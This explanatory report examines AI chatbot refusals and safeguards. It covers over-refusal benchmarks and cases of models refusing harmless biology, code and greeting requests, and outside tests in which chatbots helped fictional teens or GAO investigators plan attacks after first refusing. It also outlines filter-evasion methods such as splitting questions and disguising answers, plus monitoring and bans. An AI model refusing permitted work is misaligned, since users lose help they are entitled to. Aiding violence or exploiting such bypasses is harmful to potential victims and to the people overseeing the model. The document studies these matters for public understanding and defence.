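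Röttger and colleagues think most of the errors came from models reacting to particular words and missing the meaning of the sentence. With its safety instructions, Llama 2 refused to explain how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. When asked why black beans should never be president, Mistral 7B objected to mocking "the idea of a legume being president". Some errors looked arbitrary. With safety instructions, Mistral 7B would not justify discrimination against Romani or non-binary people, but readily justified it against disabled and trans people.

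Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the method in *OR-Bench*. They had one AI model write harmful requests and rewrite them as harmless ones, then had three other models vote on whether each result was harmless. This produced 80,000 harmless requests. They tested 32 models on these, on about 600 harmful requests, and on a hard set of about 1,000 harmless requests that several leading models had refused. This selection makes refusal rates on the hard set much higher than any ordinary user would see.

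Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the hard set and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 43.8%. Meta's largest Llama 2 model refused 96%, while a similar-sized Llama 3.1 model refused 3%. OpenAI's and Google's results show the trade-off more plainly. OpenAI cut the rate for GPT-3.5 from 57% to 13% over three releases, but the last of these refused only 62% of the harmful requests. Google's Gemini 1.5 models, by contrast, refused far more harmless requests than Gemini 1.0 Pro but were also much safer.

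Across all 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones was 0.89, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the models in the same order. In 2024, people were therefore usually right to infer that a chatbot that often refused harmless requests would also refuse a crude request for something dangerous.

The harmful requests in this comparison were plainly worded, however. Someone determined to misuse a model would rephrase them or use a bypass, and the correlation doesn't show how well a model that often refuses harmless requests would resist those tactics. Cui and colleagues tested several defenses against bypasses on two models and found that most of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The ratio between the two increases varied a lot. Instructing GPT-3.5 to be both helpful and safe raised its refusal rate by about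 35 percentage points for harmful requests and about 55 points for harmless ones. For a Mistral model, the increases were about 20 and 10 points.

### How often current models over-refuse

Leading models now pass the older tests easily. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports results for six models on several of these tests, run in August 2026. HarmBench, in the last column, is a collection of harmful requests.

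| Model | Refused, XSTest (harmless) | Refused, OR-Bench hard set (harmless) | Refused, HarmBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 94.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.6% | 23.6% | 94.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 91.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 82.2% |

The figures for Opus 5 include requests that Anthropic's filter blocked. On the OR-Bench hard set, the filter blocked 17.4% of requests and the model declined another 6.2%, so nearly three-quarters of these over-refusals came from the filter.

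Models that refuse more harmful requests still tend to refuse more harmless ones. Across these six models, the rank correlation between the last two columns is 0.89, the same as in 2024. Six models are too few for the exact figure to mean much, and these harmful requests were also plainly worded.

Companies can sometimes improve how a model handles unsafe requests while also reducing unnecessary refusals. In September 2026, OpenAI reported both improvements in GPT-6 Astra over its predecessor. In Anthropic's tests of computer security tasks, however, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

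Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) contains the lowest refusal rates. The company tested harmless requests on sensitive subjects in seven languages. The model refused none of them on its own and 0.34% when given the safety instructions used on the claude.ai website. The same instructions raised the share of harmful requests it handled safely from 94.7% to 99.5%.

Anthropic ran those tests without the extra filters used in its public products. Measured the same way, the earlier Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests. But *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that in July, with the filters running, the model refused 1,115 of 1,122 items on a test about rare diseases. Two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused none. The refused questions were supposed to go to an older model for an answer, but they did not. Anthropic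 loosened the biology filter in August.

Refusals of harmless biology prompts were already a problem before Fable 5. *RefusalBench* (2026) includes 12 harmless prompts about biological research, each tried five times. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of these attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. Models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon refused less than 1% of prompts across the whole test, but some of those prompts were not classed as harmless, so the low rates may reflect weak safeguards as much as good judgment.

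The newer filters still block some harmless work. *GlobeBench* (October 2026) tests how well 20 models can simulate environments such as games and computer code. Four Claude models accounted for every refusal that came from a provider. Fable 5 refused 80% of the items and Fable 5.1 refused 41%. Fable 5.1 refused 71% of the code items but only 3% of the game items, perhaps because code looks more like hacking.

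Other refusals seem to have little to do with the subject of the request. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) describes tasks in which a model chooses between a sure reward and a gamble. In one of them, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure reward came first. The researchers suspect that the wording set off a filter, but the filter's refusals include no explanation.

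The rate of over-refusal therefore varies widely, from close to zero for everyday questions to close to 100% in a few fields at certain times. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's figure that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never triggered the switch to an older model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, saw that switch on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly on science questions. Most users would rarely have seen a silly refusal, though a biologist might have seen one for almost every question.

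### What an observer can learn from one silly refusal

Suppose chatbots with strict safeguards refuse 10% of harmless requests and those with lax safeguards refuse 2%, and an observer thinks a particular chatbot is equally likely to be strict or lax. If the observer sees it refuse a harmless request, the probability that it is strict rises from 50% to 83%, because out of 100 strict and 100 lax chatbots, 10 strict and 2 lax ones would refuse (10 out of 12). If both kinds refused harmless requests equally often, the probability would stay at 50%.

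How much an observer can learn about a chatbot's safeguards from one silly refusal depends on which chatbots it could be. If it is either Llama 2 with its safety instructions or Mistral 7B without any, XSTest's 2023 figures imply that one such refusal makes it almost certain to be Llama 2. The share of crude harmful requests the observer should expect it to refuse then rises from about 62% to 98%. If it is either Llama 2 or GPT-4, the same refusal again points to Llama 2, but the expected share rises only from 98.5% to 99.2%. In that case, the observer has learned that the safeguard is clumsy, but almost nothing about how many harmful requests it stops.

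An observer can also judge a system's strictness correctly and still be overconfident about how well it stops determined misusers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strict systems stop 98% of crude requests and 40% of skilled bypass attempts, while lax ones stop 60% and 30%. After the silly refusal, the observer's expected catch rate rises from 79% to 92% for crude requests, but only from 35% to 38% for skilled attempts. Someone who thinks of "strict" as one general quality will expect a similar improvement against both, and so will overestimate how many skilled attempts the system stops.

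Most people learn about silly refusals from screenshots, which are much weaker evidence than measured error rates. If a chatbot receives a million harmless requests on sensitive subjects and refuses 0.34% of them, it makes 3,400 mistaken refusals, and one funny example is enough for a screenshot. Almost any popular chatbot will eventually produce one, whether its safeguards are strict or lax, so seeing a screenshot should barely change anyone's estimate of those safeguards. In June 2026, *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* relayed complaints that a greeting had set off Fable 5's filter. The story is embarrassing for Anthropic, but readers can't tell from it how often the filter misfires or what it catches.

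### When safety looks foolish

Many people who see such a screenshot probably just laugh, without estimating anything. Some people who worry about catastrophic AI risk think the laughter does damage. Since at least 2022, when the typical refusal concerned swear words, gore or the faces of celebrities, they have argued that companies block such things mainly to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, but call this AI safety. They say the public then concludes that AI safety means censorship, and stops listening to warnings about a real catastrophe. They also call visible blocking security theater, because the model can still produce whatever the filter hides.

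These two complaints are a little odd together, because a person who thinks AI safety is a joke is unlikely to be reassured by it. Both could be true of different people, but then evidence for one doesn't support the other. Supporters of the argument have cited mocking posts on social media, which are evidence only for the complaint about reputation.

Skeptics have made some good replies. They argue that few people think an image generator is safe but would change their mind if it drew something violent. In their view, people already know these systems can do harm and see the filters as an obvious patch, so the filters create little false confidence. Skeptics also argue that some blocking prevents real abuse, since people had already manipulated a bot built on GPT-3 into making violent threats. Finally, they say the dispute between people who worry about catastrophe and people who worry about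 bias and offensive content is much older than the filters, so removing the filters would not end it.

The reply about the obvious patch fits the surveys, which found little public confidence in AI companies, but neither side tested its claim about what people think. The stakes have risen since 2022 because companies now use the same kind of notice for biological weapons as for bad language, and a user who has learned to dismiss one may dismiss the other. It would help if companies followed the critics' most practical suggestion, which is to say so when they block something for legal reasons and to use the word "safety" only for actual danger.

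By 2024 over-refusal was familiar enough to parody. That February, the artists' studio Brain released Goody-2, a chatbot that refuses every request. Asked why the sky is blue, it declined because the answer might lead somebody to look straight at the sun. Goody-2 illustrates a point Röttger and colleagues had already made, that a chatbot that never answers is safe but useless. People who find refusals funny can still worry about AI. The blogger thezvi, who has written about catastrophic AI risk for years, called the range of biology questions that Fable 5 blocked "sometimes comically" broad in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

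Complaints are also poor evidence of how a safeguard has changed. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) reported that after an update in late August, users of Google's Gemini app complained that it blocked fiction and even a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. It also cited one user's 26 tests, which supposedly showed explicit images getting past the same filters. If these reports are accurate, over-refusal increased without any gain in protection. However, the article relies on forum posts and app reviews, and it gives two dates for the post describing the tests, one of them a day after the article was published. It is reasonable evidence that some users were angry, but not that Google tightened its filters.

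### Refusals as political bias

Some people see a political motive in refusals. In early 2023, users shared screenshots in which ChatGPT declined to write a poem praising Donald Trump but wrote one praising Joe Biden. Later that year, Elon Musk's company xAI advertised its chatbot Grok as willing to answer questions that most other chatbots reject. Conservatives and libertarians who already distrusted technology companies could easily attribute such refusals to political bias. Refusals also annoy people on the left, because filters that block sexual content can also block sex education and discussion of gay and transgender life.

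An inconsistent refusal looks deliberate even when it is accidental. Mistral 7B treated Romani people differently from disabled people for no obvious political reason, and Röttger and colleagues attributed such inconsistencies to safety instructions being a crude tool. A user who saw only one of those answers could easily have taken it for the developer's opinion.

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI" that required federal agencies to buy only models that met standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. One of its examples was a model that had refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but accepted the same request for other races. The refusal helped to justify government action against bias. The case doesn't support the fear that refusals make officials complacent about dangerous capabilities, though it may have drawn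 some political attention away from those dangers.

### The tone of a refusal

The wording of refusals may add to the resentment. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, put 200 harmful requests to 16 models and had another AI model classify the 3,200 responses, after checking its judgment against human readers on 100 of them. The models withheld what the user wanted in 77% of cases, and complied fully or partly in 21%. (A filter blocked most of the rest.)

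Of the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, such as that the request was harmful or wrong. Another 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the company's rules and 1% claimed that the model was unable to help. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals. About 90% of refusals were explicit, and none of the models hedged. The share of refusals by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that included an apology fell from more than 90% in early 2024 to between 0% and 4% in early 2026.

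Li and colleagues argue that this style puts the blame on the user. About 40% of refusals about suicide and self-harm described the request as wrong, even though clinical guidance recommends a nonjudgmental attitude. The requests in the study were harmful, so some disapproval was often justified. The same tone is more insulting in an over-refusal, because the user has done nothing wrong. This may help explain why silly refusals cause more anger than ordinary software errors.

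The reasons models give for refusing could also affect who people think is in control. "The company doesn't allow this" suggests that somebody has set a limit and enforces it. "This would be wrong" makes the refusal sound like the model's own decision, which users may find more reassuring or more worrying. Li and colleagues did not test how users react, so the effect is unknown. Only 6% of refusals mention rules, however, so few users see a direct statement that the company is in charge.

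### From refusals to partial answers

Companies can avoid many silly refusals by no longer limiting their models to either answering or refusing. OpenAI introduced an alternative, which it calls safe completions, with GPT-5 in August 2025. It had previously trained its models to judge whether a request was acceptable and then comply or refuse. This works badly when the same question could come from a harmless person or a dangerous one. For instance, a fireworks technician and a bomb maker might both want to know exactly how much electric current will ignite a certain mixture.

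With safe completions, OpenAI trains the model on whether its *answer* is safe. The training penalizes answers that break the safety rules, more heavily when the possible harm is worse, and rewards the most helpful of the safe answers. The most helpful safe answer may be a full answer, general advice without the dangerous details, or a refusal that gives a reason and offers an alternative. For the fireworks question, the model might advise following the manufacturer's specifications without giving figures for the electrical current.

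In its own tests, OpenAI compared the method with its older training and reported that models became safer and more helpful. Safety improved most on requests that could serve good or bad ends, and the remaining failures were less severe. Other developers' models now do something similar, at least some of the time. In Li and colleagues' study, 39% of refusals included a safe substitute for what the user had wanted.

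Partial answers should reduce ridicule, because a user who gets most of what they need has little reason to post about it online. But Zheng and colleagues' experiment showed that partial answers are harder to recognize as a safeguard. OpenAI says it trains its models to explain openly when and why they refuse, but users can still mistake general advice for a complete answer. Fewer visible refusals would give the public less reason to feel reassured, alarmed or scornful, or to think about safeguards at all.

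Hiding a limit completely also causes problems. Willison (2026) and others drew attention to Fable 5's hidden limits on help with building advanced AI. Anthropic expected the limits to affect only about 0.03% of traffic, but they caused an outcry, partly because any disappointing answer might have been deliberately weakened. According to Tech Jack Solutions, within two days Anthropic admitted to the "wrong tradeoff" and began openly passing such requests to an older model.

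## Outside tests of chatbots asked to help with violence

Researchers and officials have posed as people planning attacks to see how chatbots respond. Two such tests got wide coverage in 2026. In one, ten chatbots talked to fictional teenagers who showed signs of wanting to hurt people. In the other, four chatbots refused US government investigators, who then kept trying.

### Ten chatbots and a make-believe teenager

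The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit watchdog, ran the first test with CNN in November and December 2025 and published the results in March 2026. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers opened accounts in the name of 13-year-old boys and tested each chatbot on 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and attacks on synagogues. The boys supposedly lived in the United States and Ireland, according to LexisNexis' *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*.

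According to eWeek's *AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan Violence, Study Reveals*, the researchers began each conversation with grievance and distress and steered it toward planning, and the chatbots' answers often became more dangerous along the way. The researchers also planted clues, such as racist remarks. Some of the later questions would have been harmless from almost anyone else, so a chatbot had to judge the conversation as a whole. CCDH counted advice on where to attack or what weapons to use as help.

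| Chatbot | Share of responses that helped |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% |
| Meta AI | 97% |
| Character.AI, ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Replika | More than 50% each |
| Claude, Snapchat's My AI | Less than 50% each |
| All ten together | About 75% |

The six chatbots in the middle of the table helped more often than "more than half" suggests. If all ten chatbots gave about the same number of responses, those six must have helped at least three-quarters of the time on average for the overall figure to reach 75%.

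CCDH also recorded how often a chatbot tried to talk the user out of violence. Claude did so in 76% of its responses and the ten chatbots together in 12%, so the other nine averaged about 5%. Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases. No other chatbot did so explicitly, according to the blog post *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*.

Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that in one response, Microsoft's Copilot wrote "I need to be careful here" and then gave detailed advice about weapons. A user who saw only the first sentence would have been falsely confident that the safeguard was working.

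### How far OpenAI's objection holds

OpenAI said the study was flawed. OpenAI and Google both said they had released new models since the tests, and Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problem. CNN gave its findings to all ten companies, and several replied that they had improved safety, according to Creative Collaboration's *ChatGPT, Meta AI, and Gemini help plan violence, report says* (2026). Gizmodo found the results alarming but limited in scope and statistical rigor.

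Some of this criticism is fair, because the study defined help broadly. Newser's *Chatbots Thought They Were Teens, Encouraged Violence* (2026) mentions that the definition included office addresses, which anyone can look up and which matter much less than advice on weapons. Two chatbots could therefore get the same score even if one gave much more dangerous answers.

The study also used only 18 scenarios. The researchers sent hundreds of prompts, but the answers within a scenario are not independent, because a chatbot that helps with one question will probably help with the next. If a chatbot helped in 12 of the 18 scenarios, its true rate of helping could be between about 41% and 87%, so small differences between chatbots could be due to chance.

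These weaknesses do not explain the large differences, because all ten chatbots faced the same scenarios and the same definition of help. Perplexity helped every time, while Claude and My AI mostly refused. Part of the gap may reflect general caution, since a chatbot that refused every question about weapons would get a perfect score on a test like this. In Jordan's later tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused more of the OR-Bench hard set than the other five models. But it refused hardly any of the easier harmless requests in XSTest, so it was not simply reacting to violent words.

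The companies may well be right about new models, but only repeating the test could confirm it. CCDH's figures are too rough to measure how often chatbots catch dangerous requests, but they are good evidence that in late 2025 most popular chatbots often helped a user who had given clear signs of planning violence. The published accounts don't describe any elaborate method of getting around the chatbots' safeguards.

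### Four chatbots that refused and then helped

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, ran a harder test in spring 2026. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it to look into malicious uses of AI. Meyer (2026) reported in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* that GAO investigators posed as ordinary users. They chose the four most-used chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and randomly assigned each to one of two attack scenarios.

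GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), publicly released on November 18, reports that the safeguards responded in all four cases by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts. The investigators got past them each time, and the chatbot gave information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. Each test took less than 12 hours. GAO checked the information through its own research, surveillance and interviews with experts. It did not disclose which chatbot produced which plan, and it redacted details that might help an attacker.

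GAO cautioned that the information "wasn't new", but the chatbots had turned it into workable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Because the information was already available, a patient attacker could have managed without AI. The time saved still matters, because some people who would give up during weeks of research might persist if planning took only an afternoon.

The caveat also limits what the result can show about other dangers. Companies use their strictest filters for subjects such as biological weapons, where they worry about giving help that a person could not find elsewhere. Anthropic's biology filter for Fable 5 did not reach its launch form until after GAO's tests. GAO's report therefore falls well short of showing that every safeguard on every subject is equally easy to beat.

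GAO tested each chatbot only once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). A single success cannot show whether a chatbot would give way nearly every time or only occasionally. But GAO succeeded with all four chatbots. If each could resist 90% of efforts like GAO's, that would happen only once in 10,000 tries. If each could resist half of them, it would happen about once in 16. So it is very unlikely that all four had strong protection against this kind of persistence, though one of them might have.

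Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told GAO in general terms that they continually test their systems, use several layers of security and had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also described, on October 30, new limits on what ChatGPT will tell users about violence and weapons. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology, acknowledged the companies' assurances but concluded that the technology "can be dangerous" in its current state.

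These improvements may all be real, but the public cannot learn from a promise of better safeguards, or from a refusal, what share of determined attackers will now fail. Users also mostly cannot see some of the safeguards, such as classifiers and account bans, at work. Bans can also be evaded. The attacker in a February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, got around a ChatGPT ban by opening a second account.

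### Many refusals and a low catch rate

If each GAO test had ended after its first part, the safeguards would have appeared to work. Most users who are refused stop there because they have no reason to continue. An attacker has reason to keep trying and may then see the same chatbot's safeguards fail.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard stops 90% of harmful requests. An attacker needs five separate pieces of information and will ask for each one up to 20 times. If every attempt is independent and the company does not close the account, the attacker has an 88% chance of getting any given piece and a 52% chance of getting all five. The attacker will see almost 40 refusals on average. Someone who gave up at the first refusal would get all five pieces only once in 100,000 tries.

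In this example, the safeguard has a high catch rate for single requests but offers poor protection against someone who keeps trying. Real attempts are not independent, because a company that notices a string of refusals can suspend the account, and GAO's investigators encountered that kind of response. Even so, an attacker can be refused many times and still succeed. A refusal shows that the chatbot has a safeguard that caught this request. Measuring how often the safeguard works requires counting the harmful requests that the chatbot answered.

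Other testers have had similar results on other subjects. PBS reported on a study in which ChatGPT refused some questions from researchers posing as teenagers, who then easily got the information anyway. GAO has noted elsewhere that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards for the US government, and others have found that no AI system can be fully secured. People who understood this would not be shocked by GAO's result, and would ask how much time and skill it takes to get past a safeguard rather than whether anyone can.

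### Judging one chatbot by another

People may also wrongly assume that all chatbots behave alike. A parent who has seen Claude refuse an alarming question might expect the chatbot on their child's phone to refuse it too. In CCDH's test, however, Meta AI helped in 97% of its responses. Engadget cites a Pew finding that 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 have used a chatbot, and their parents may well use a different one.

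The differences are probably even wider outside the ten best-known products. *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* describes tests by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism. When a tester expressed fear of crime by migrants, Arya, a chatbot from the social network Gab, replied "Arm your household now." Nomi, a companion chatbot, at first defended feminism against a hostile user but dropped its objections after ten exchanges. Small developers like these can benefit from a reputation for caution that larger companies built, much as the worse sites in Edelman's study benefited from the TRUSTe seal's early reputation.

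This mistake may not be common, however. Claude refused most consistently in CCDH's test, but far fewer Americans use it than ChatGPT, so few people get their idea of chatbots directly from Claude. Many more have probably heard about its refusals secondhand, often as a joke. Pew's question about confidence grouped US companies together, so the answers cannot show whether people distinguish between them. Researchers could test this by showing people refusals by one named chatbot and then asking how another would respond to the same request.

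Someone who reads that chatbots help with violence 75% of the time on average will think too well of Perplexity and too badly of Claude. But a person who correctly ranks Claude above the others could still expect too much of it, because it was one of the four chatbots that gave GAO's investigators usable information. The two results are compatible, since CCDH mostly tested whether a chatbot would recognize a troubled teenager's intentions, while GAO tested whether it could withstand adults who were trying to defeat its safeguards. The companies may also have changed their models in the months between the tests.

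### What readers learn from the news

Few people will test a safeguard themselves, so they would learn mainly from news reports that a refusal doesn't mean the safeguards always work. How well those reports correct false confidence depends partly on their wording. The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (2026), an AI-written comparison of 11 outlets' accounts, found that the outlets split over whether the safeguards had "failed" or had responded and then been overcome. GAO's written report describes them as having responded and then been overcome. Walsh told reporters that the safeguards "failed", though he added that this was in a single test of each company.

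Both descriptions are defensible, but readers could learn different things from them. "Failed" may suggest that the chatbots simply handed over the plans. Dille (2026) used a version of that wording in the summary line of *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, writing that the guardrails "failed to prevent" the investigators from developing their plans. ABC News put "despite safeguards" in its headline, which is closer to telling people with false confidence what they need to hear, that the chatbots had safeguards but these were not enough.

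Fortune's more dramatic headline, *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* (Lichtenberg, 2026), could make a hurried reader think the chatbots had been plotting on their own initiative. That reader might become more afraid of AI without learning anything about refusals. According to The Stochastic Parrot, the outlets also varied in how fully they reported GAO's caveats that the information was not new, that each chatbot was tested only once, and that the sample was too small for statistical conclusions.

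Coverage of successful bypasses can also lead readers to decide that refusals are worthless and underestimate what safeguards do against impulsive or unskilled people, who may be the majority of those who ask. If some would-be attackers avoid chatbots because they expect a refusal, as some may avoid airports because they overrate the checkpoint, this publicity also removes a little of that deterrence. The public has a strong claim to know how well the safeguards work, but the possible loss of deterrence is a good reason to publish a test's result and withhold its method, as GAO largely did.

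Among the studies already discussed, the closest evidence on whether such stories change what people believe is mixed. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, reading about the dangers of AI seemed to lower confidence in safety testing. But many Americans still had some confidence in airport screeners just after ABC's 2015 story about the failed tests. A sizable share of the public had not followed that story at all, and a report about chatbots could easily have the same limited reach.

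Pew's survey on AI dates from February 2026, before either set of results came out, so it cannot reflect their effect. Repeating its questions now would help a little, but so much else has happened in AI since then that a change in the answers would be hard to attribute to these tests. Researchers could get a clearer answer by randomly assigning people to read either an accurate account of GAO's test or an unrelated article. They could then ask both groups how many of 100 determined people would get dangerous help from a chatbot, and ask again a month later. A third group could read an account that leaves out the initial refusals, which would show whether people learn more from hearing that a safeguard failed or from hearing how it first appeared to work.

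## Safeguards the public does not see

When GAO investigators pressed four chatbots for attack plans, companies sometimes suspended an account as well as refusing. Companies use several such measures against serious misuse, and most users never encounter them. If these measures can protect people well with very few refusals, the number of refusals a person sees is a poor indicator of how well a company controls its model.

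### Filters that read both sides of a conversation

The best-documented example is a set of filters that Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to stop its AI models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of rules about what the model may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making the chemicals that an international treaty restricts most tightly. Anthropic uses AI models to write many example requests and answers based on the rules, both harmful and harmless, and trains the filters on them. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples.

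*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described the first version, in which one filter checked what the user sent and another checked the answer as the model wrote it. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, bypass attempts succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% of the time with them. The filters also refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests and raised computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic offered rewards for breaking the system, and participants found one universal bypass, a single method that works on most questions in a subject.

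Further testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could split a harmful question into pieces, scatter them through computer code and tell the model to reassemble them. They could also have the model disguise its answer, for example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that it looked innocent to a filter that saw only the answer. However, these tricks made the model less capable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that when two such methods were applied to a test of advanced science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past a filter may therefore receive poor help, although the difference between the two methods suggests that someone could find one that reduces accuracy less.

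The 2026 successor works in two stages. The first is a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that the model produces internally as it writes. The probe needs almost no extra computation, so it can check every exchange. If its score is high, a separate AI model reads the question and answer together, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the response. A false alarm in the first stage leads only to a second check, which the user doesn't notice.

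Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic from December 2025 to January 2026, in what they call a shadow deployment, which usually means that a system scores live requests without blocking any. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, but the full system flagged only 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000. So about 99% of the exchanges that first looked suspicious would have gone through without the user knowing about the second check.

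Testers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts trying to get answers to eight questions about these weapons. They found one serious weakness, which took 30 hours to discover. By exploiting it, they got answers to more than five of the questions in at least half the detail that an undefended model would give. Nobody found a method that got this much detail on all eight.

The improvement over the first version is less certain than it looks. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but Cunningham and colleagues' more recent build of the old design refused just 0.073% of real traffic. Testers found one weakness in the new design in 198,000 attempts, which is too few to estimate a rate from. They found 13 in the old design in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up about 3.7 weaknesses on average, and would turn up one or none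 about 12% of the time. Experts outside the reward program also found universal bypasses for an intermediate version, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

But even the old design was hard to defeat. The four testers who found a universal bypass took 27 hours on average, and the design refused fewer than one request in 1,000. With the new system, people who ask about chemistry or biology get most of the filter's refusals. Even if refusals fell evenly on everyone, someone who sends 300 requests would have about a 14% chance of seeing any in a month. Strong protection on a narrow subject can therefore be almost invisible to ordinary users, and most of the refusals they do see come from other safeguards.

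### Why Fable 5's filters were so visible

Fable 5 uses an extension of the same filters, yet its refusals became a running joke. The main difference is that Anthropic extended the filters from a narrow set of weapons questions to most of biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). The switches to an older model, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, made this safeguard much more visible. That figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of requests, because a session can contain many requests.

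Anthropic widened the filters because many requests in these fields are dual-use. When it loosened the biology filter in August, it gave the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with that work could come from a drug company or a poisoner. Even after the change, Fable 5 sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model.

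Blocking a safety margin of probably harmless requests also helps against bypasses. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that many bypasses get an attacker only slightly past the filter's boundary, into material in the margin rather than the dangerous material beyond it. If this is right, some over-refusals add protection.

The company's next change was harder to justify on those grounds. Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12 the US government put export controls on the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1. In Anthropic's own tests, many weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration code, including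 the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also flags harmless coding work more often. Users therefore saw more refusals, but the gain in protection was probably small, because anyone who wanted that help could get it from a less guarded model.

Other evidence suggests that Fable 5's safeguards were strong. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal cybersecurity bypass and found none, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test. Anthropic also reported that US Commerce Department researchers tested the old and new filters and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

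A company can also conceal when a safeguard acts, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's limits on AI research. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that critics of those limits included AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety had been hype to justify monopoly. A company can avoid this problem by telling users whenever a filter acts, and if the filter rarely acts, most people still won't see it.

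### Monitoring, bans and reports

A filter checks one exchange or conversation at a time, so an attacker can try to spread a plan across many of them. To catch such plans, Anthropic keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, and can look for patterns across requests.

Anthropic also has Claude assess its own conversations. After each response, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude reports whether the conversation may involve a harmful request, what kind of harm, and how urgently a person should review it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this on Fable 5 in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of conversations, Claude flagged 78% of those that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful and 94% of those it considered high priority. Since June, the method has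 uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

The 94% is measured against another AI classifier, so it omits harmful conversations that both overlook and is not the share of all misuse caught. Still, the figures show why monitoring can be more sensitive than a filter that refuses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million conversations include 100 high-priority ones. Claude would flag 94 of those and about 10,000 harmless ones. That many mistaken refusals would anger users, but users will not notice mistaken flags, and reviewers can work through the flags in order of urgency. The drawback is less privacy, since an employee may read a harmless conversation.

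When reviewers confirm misuse, the company can ban the account. Anthropic studied 832 of the accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, limiting the study to cases with enough detail to analyze. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from cyberattacks to biological misuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in every case, as The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reported, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate.

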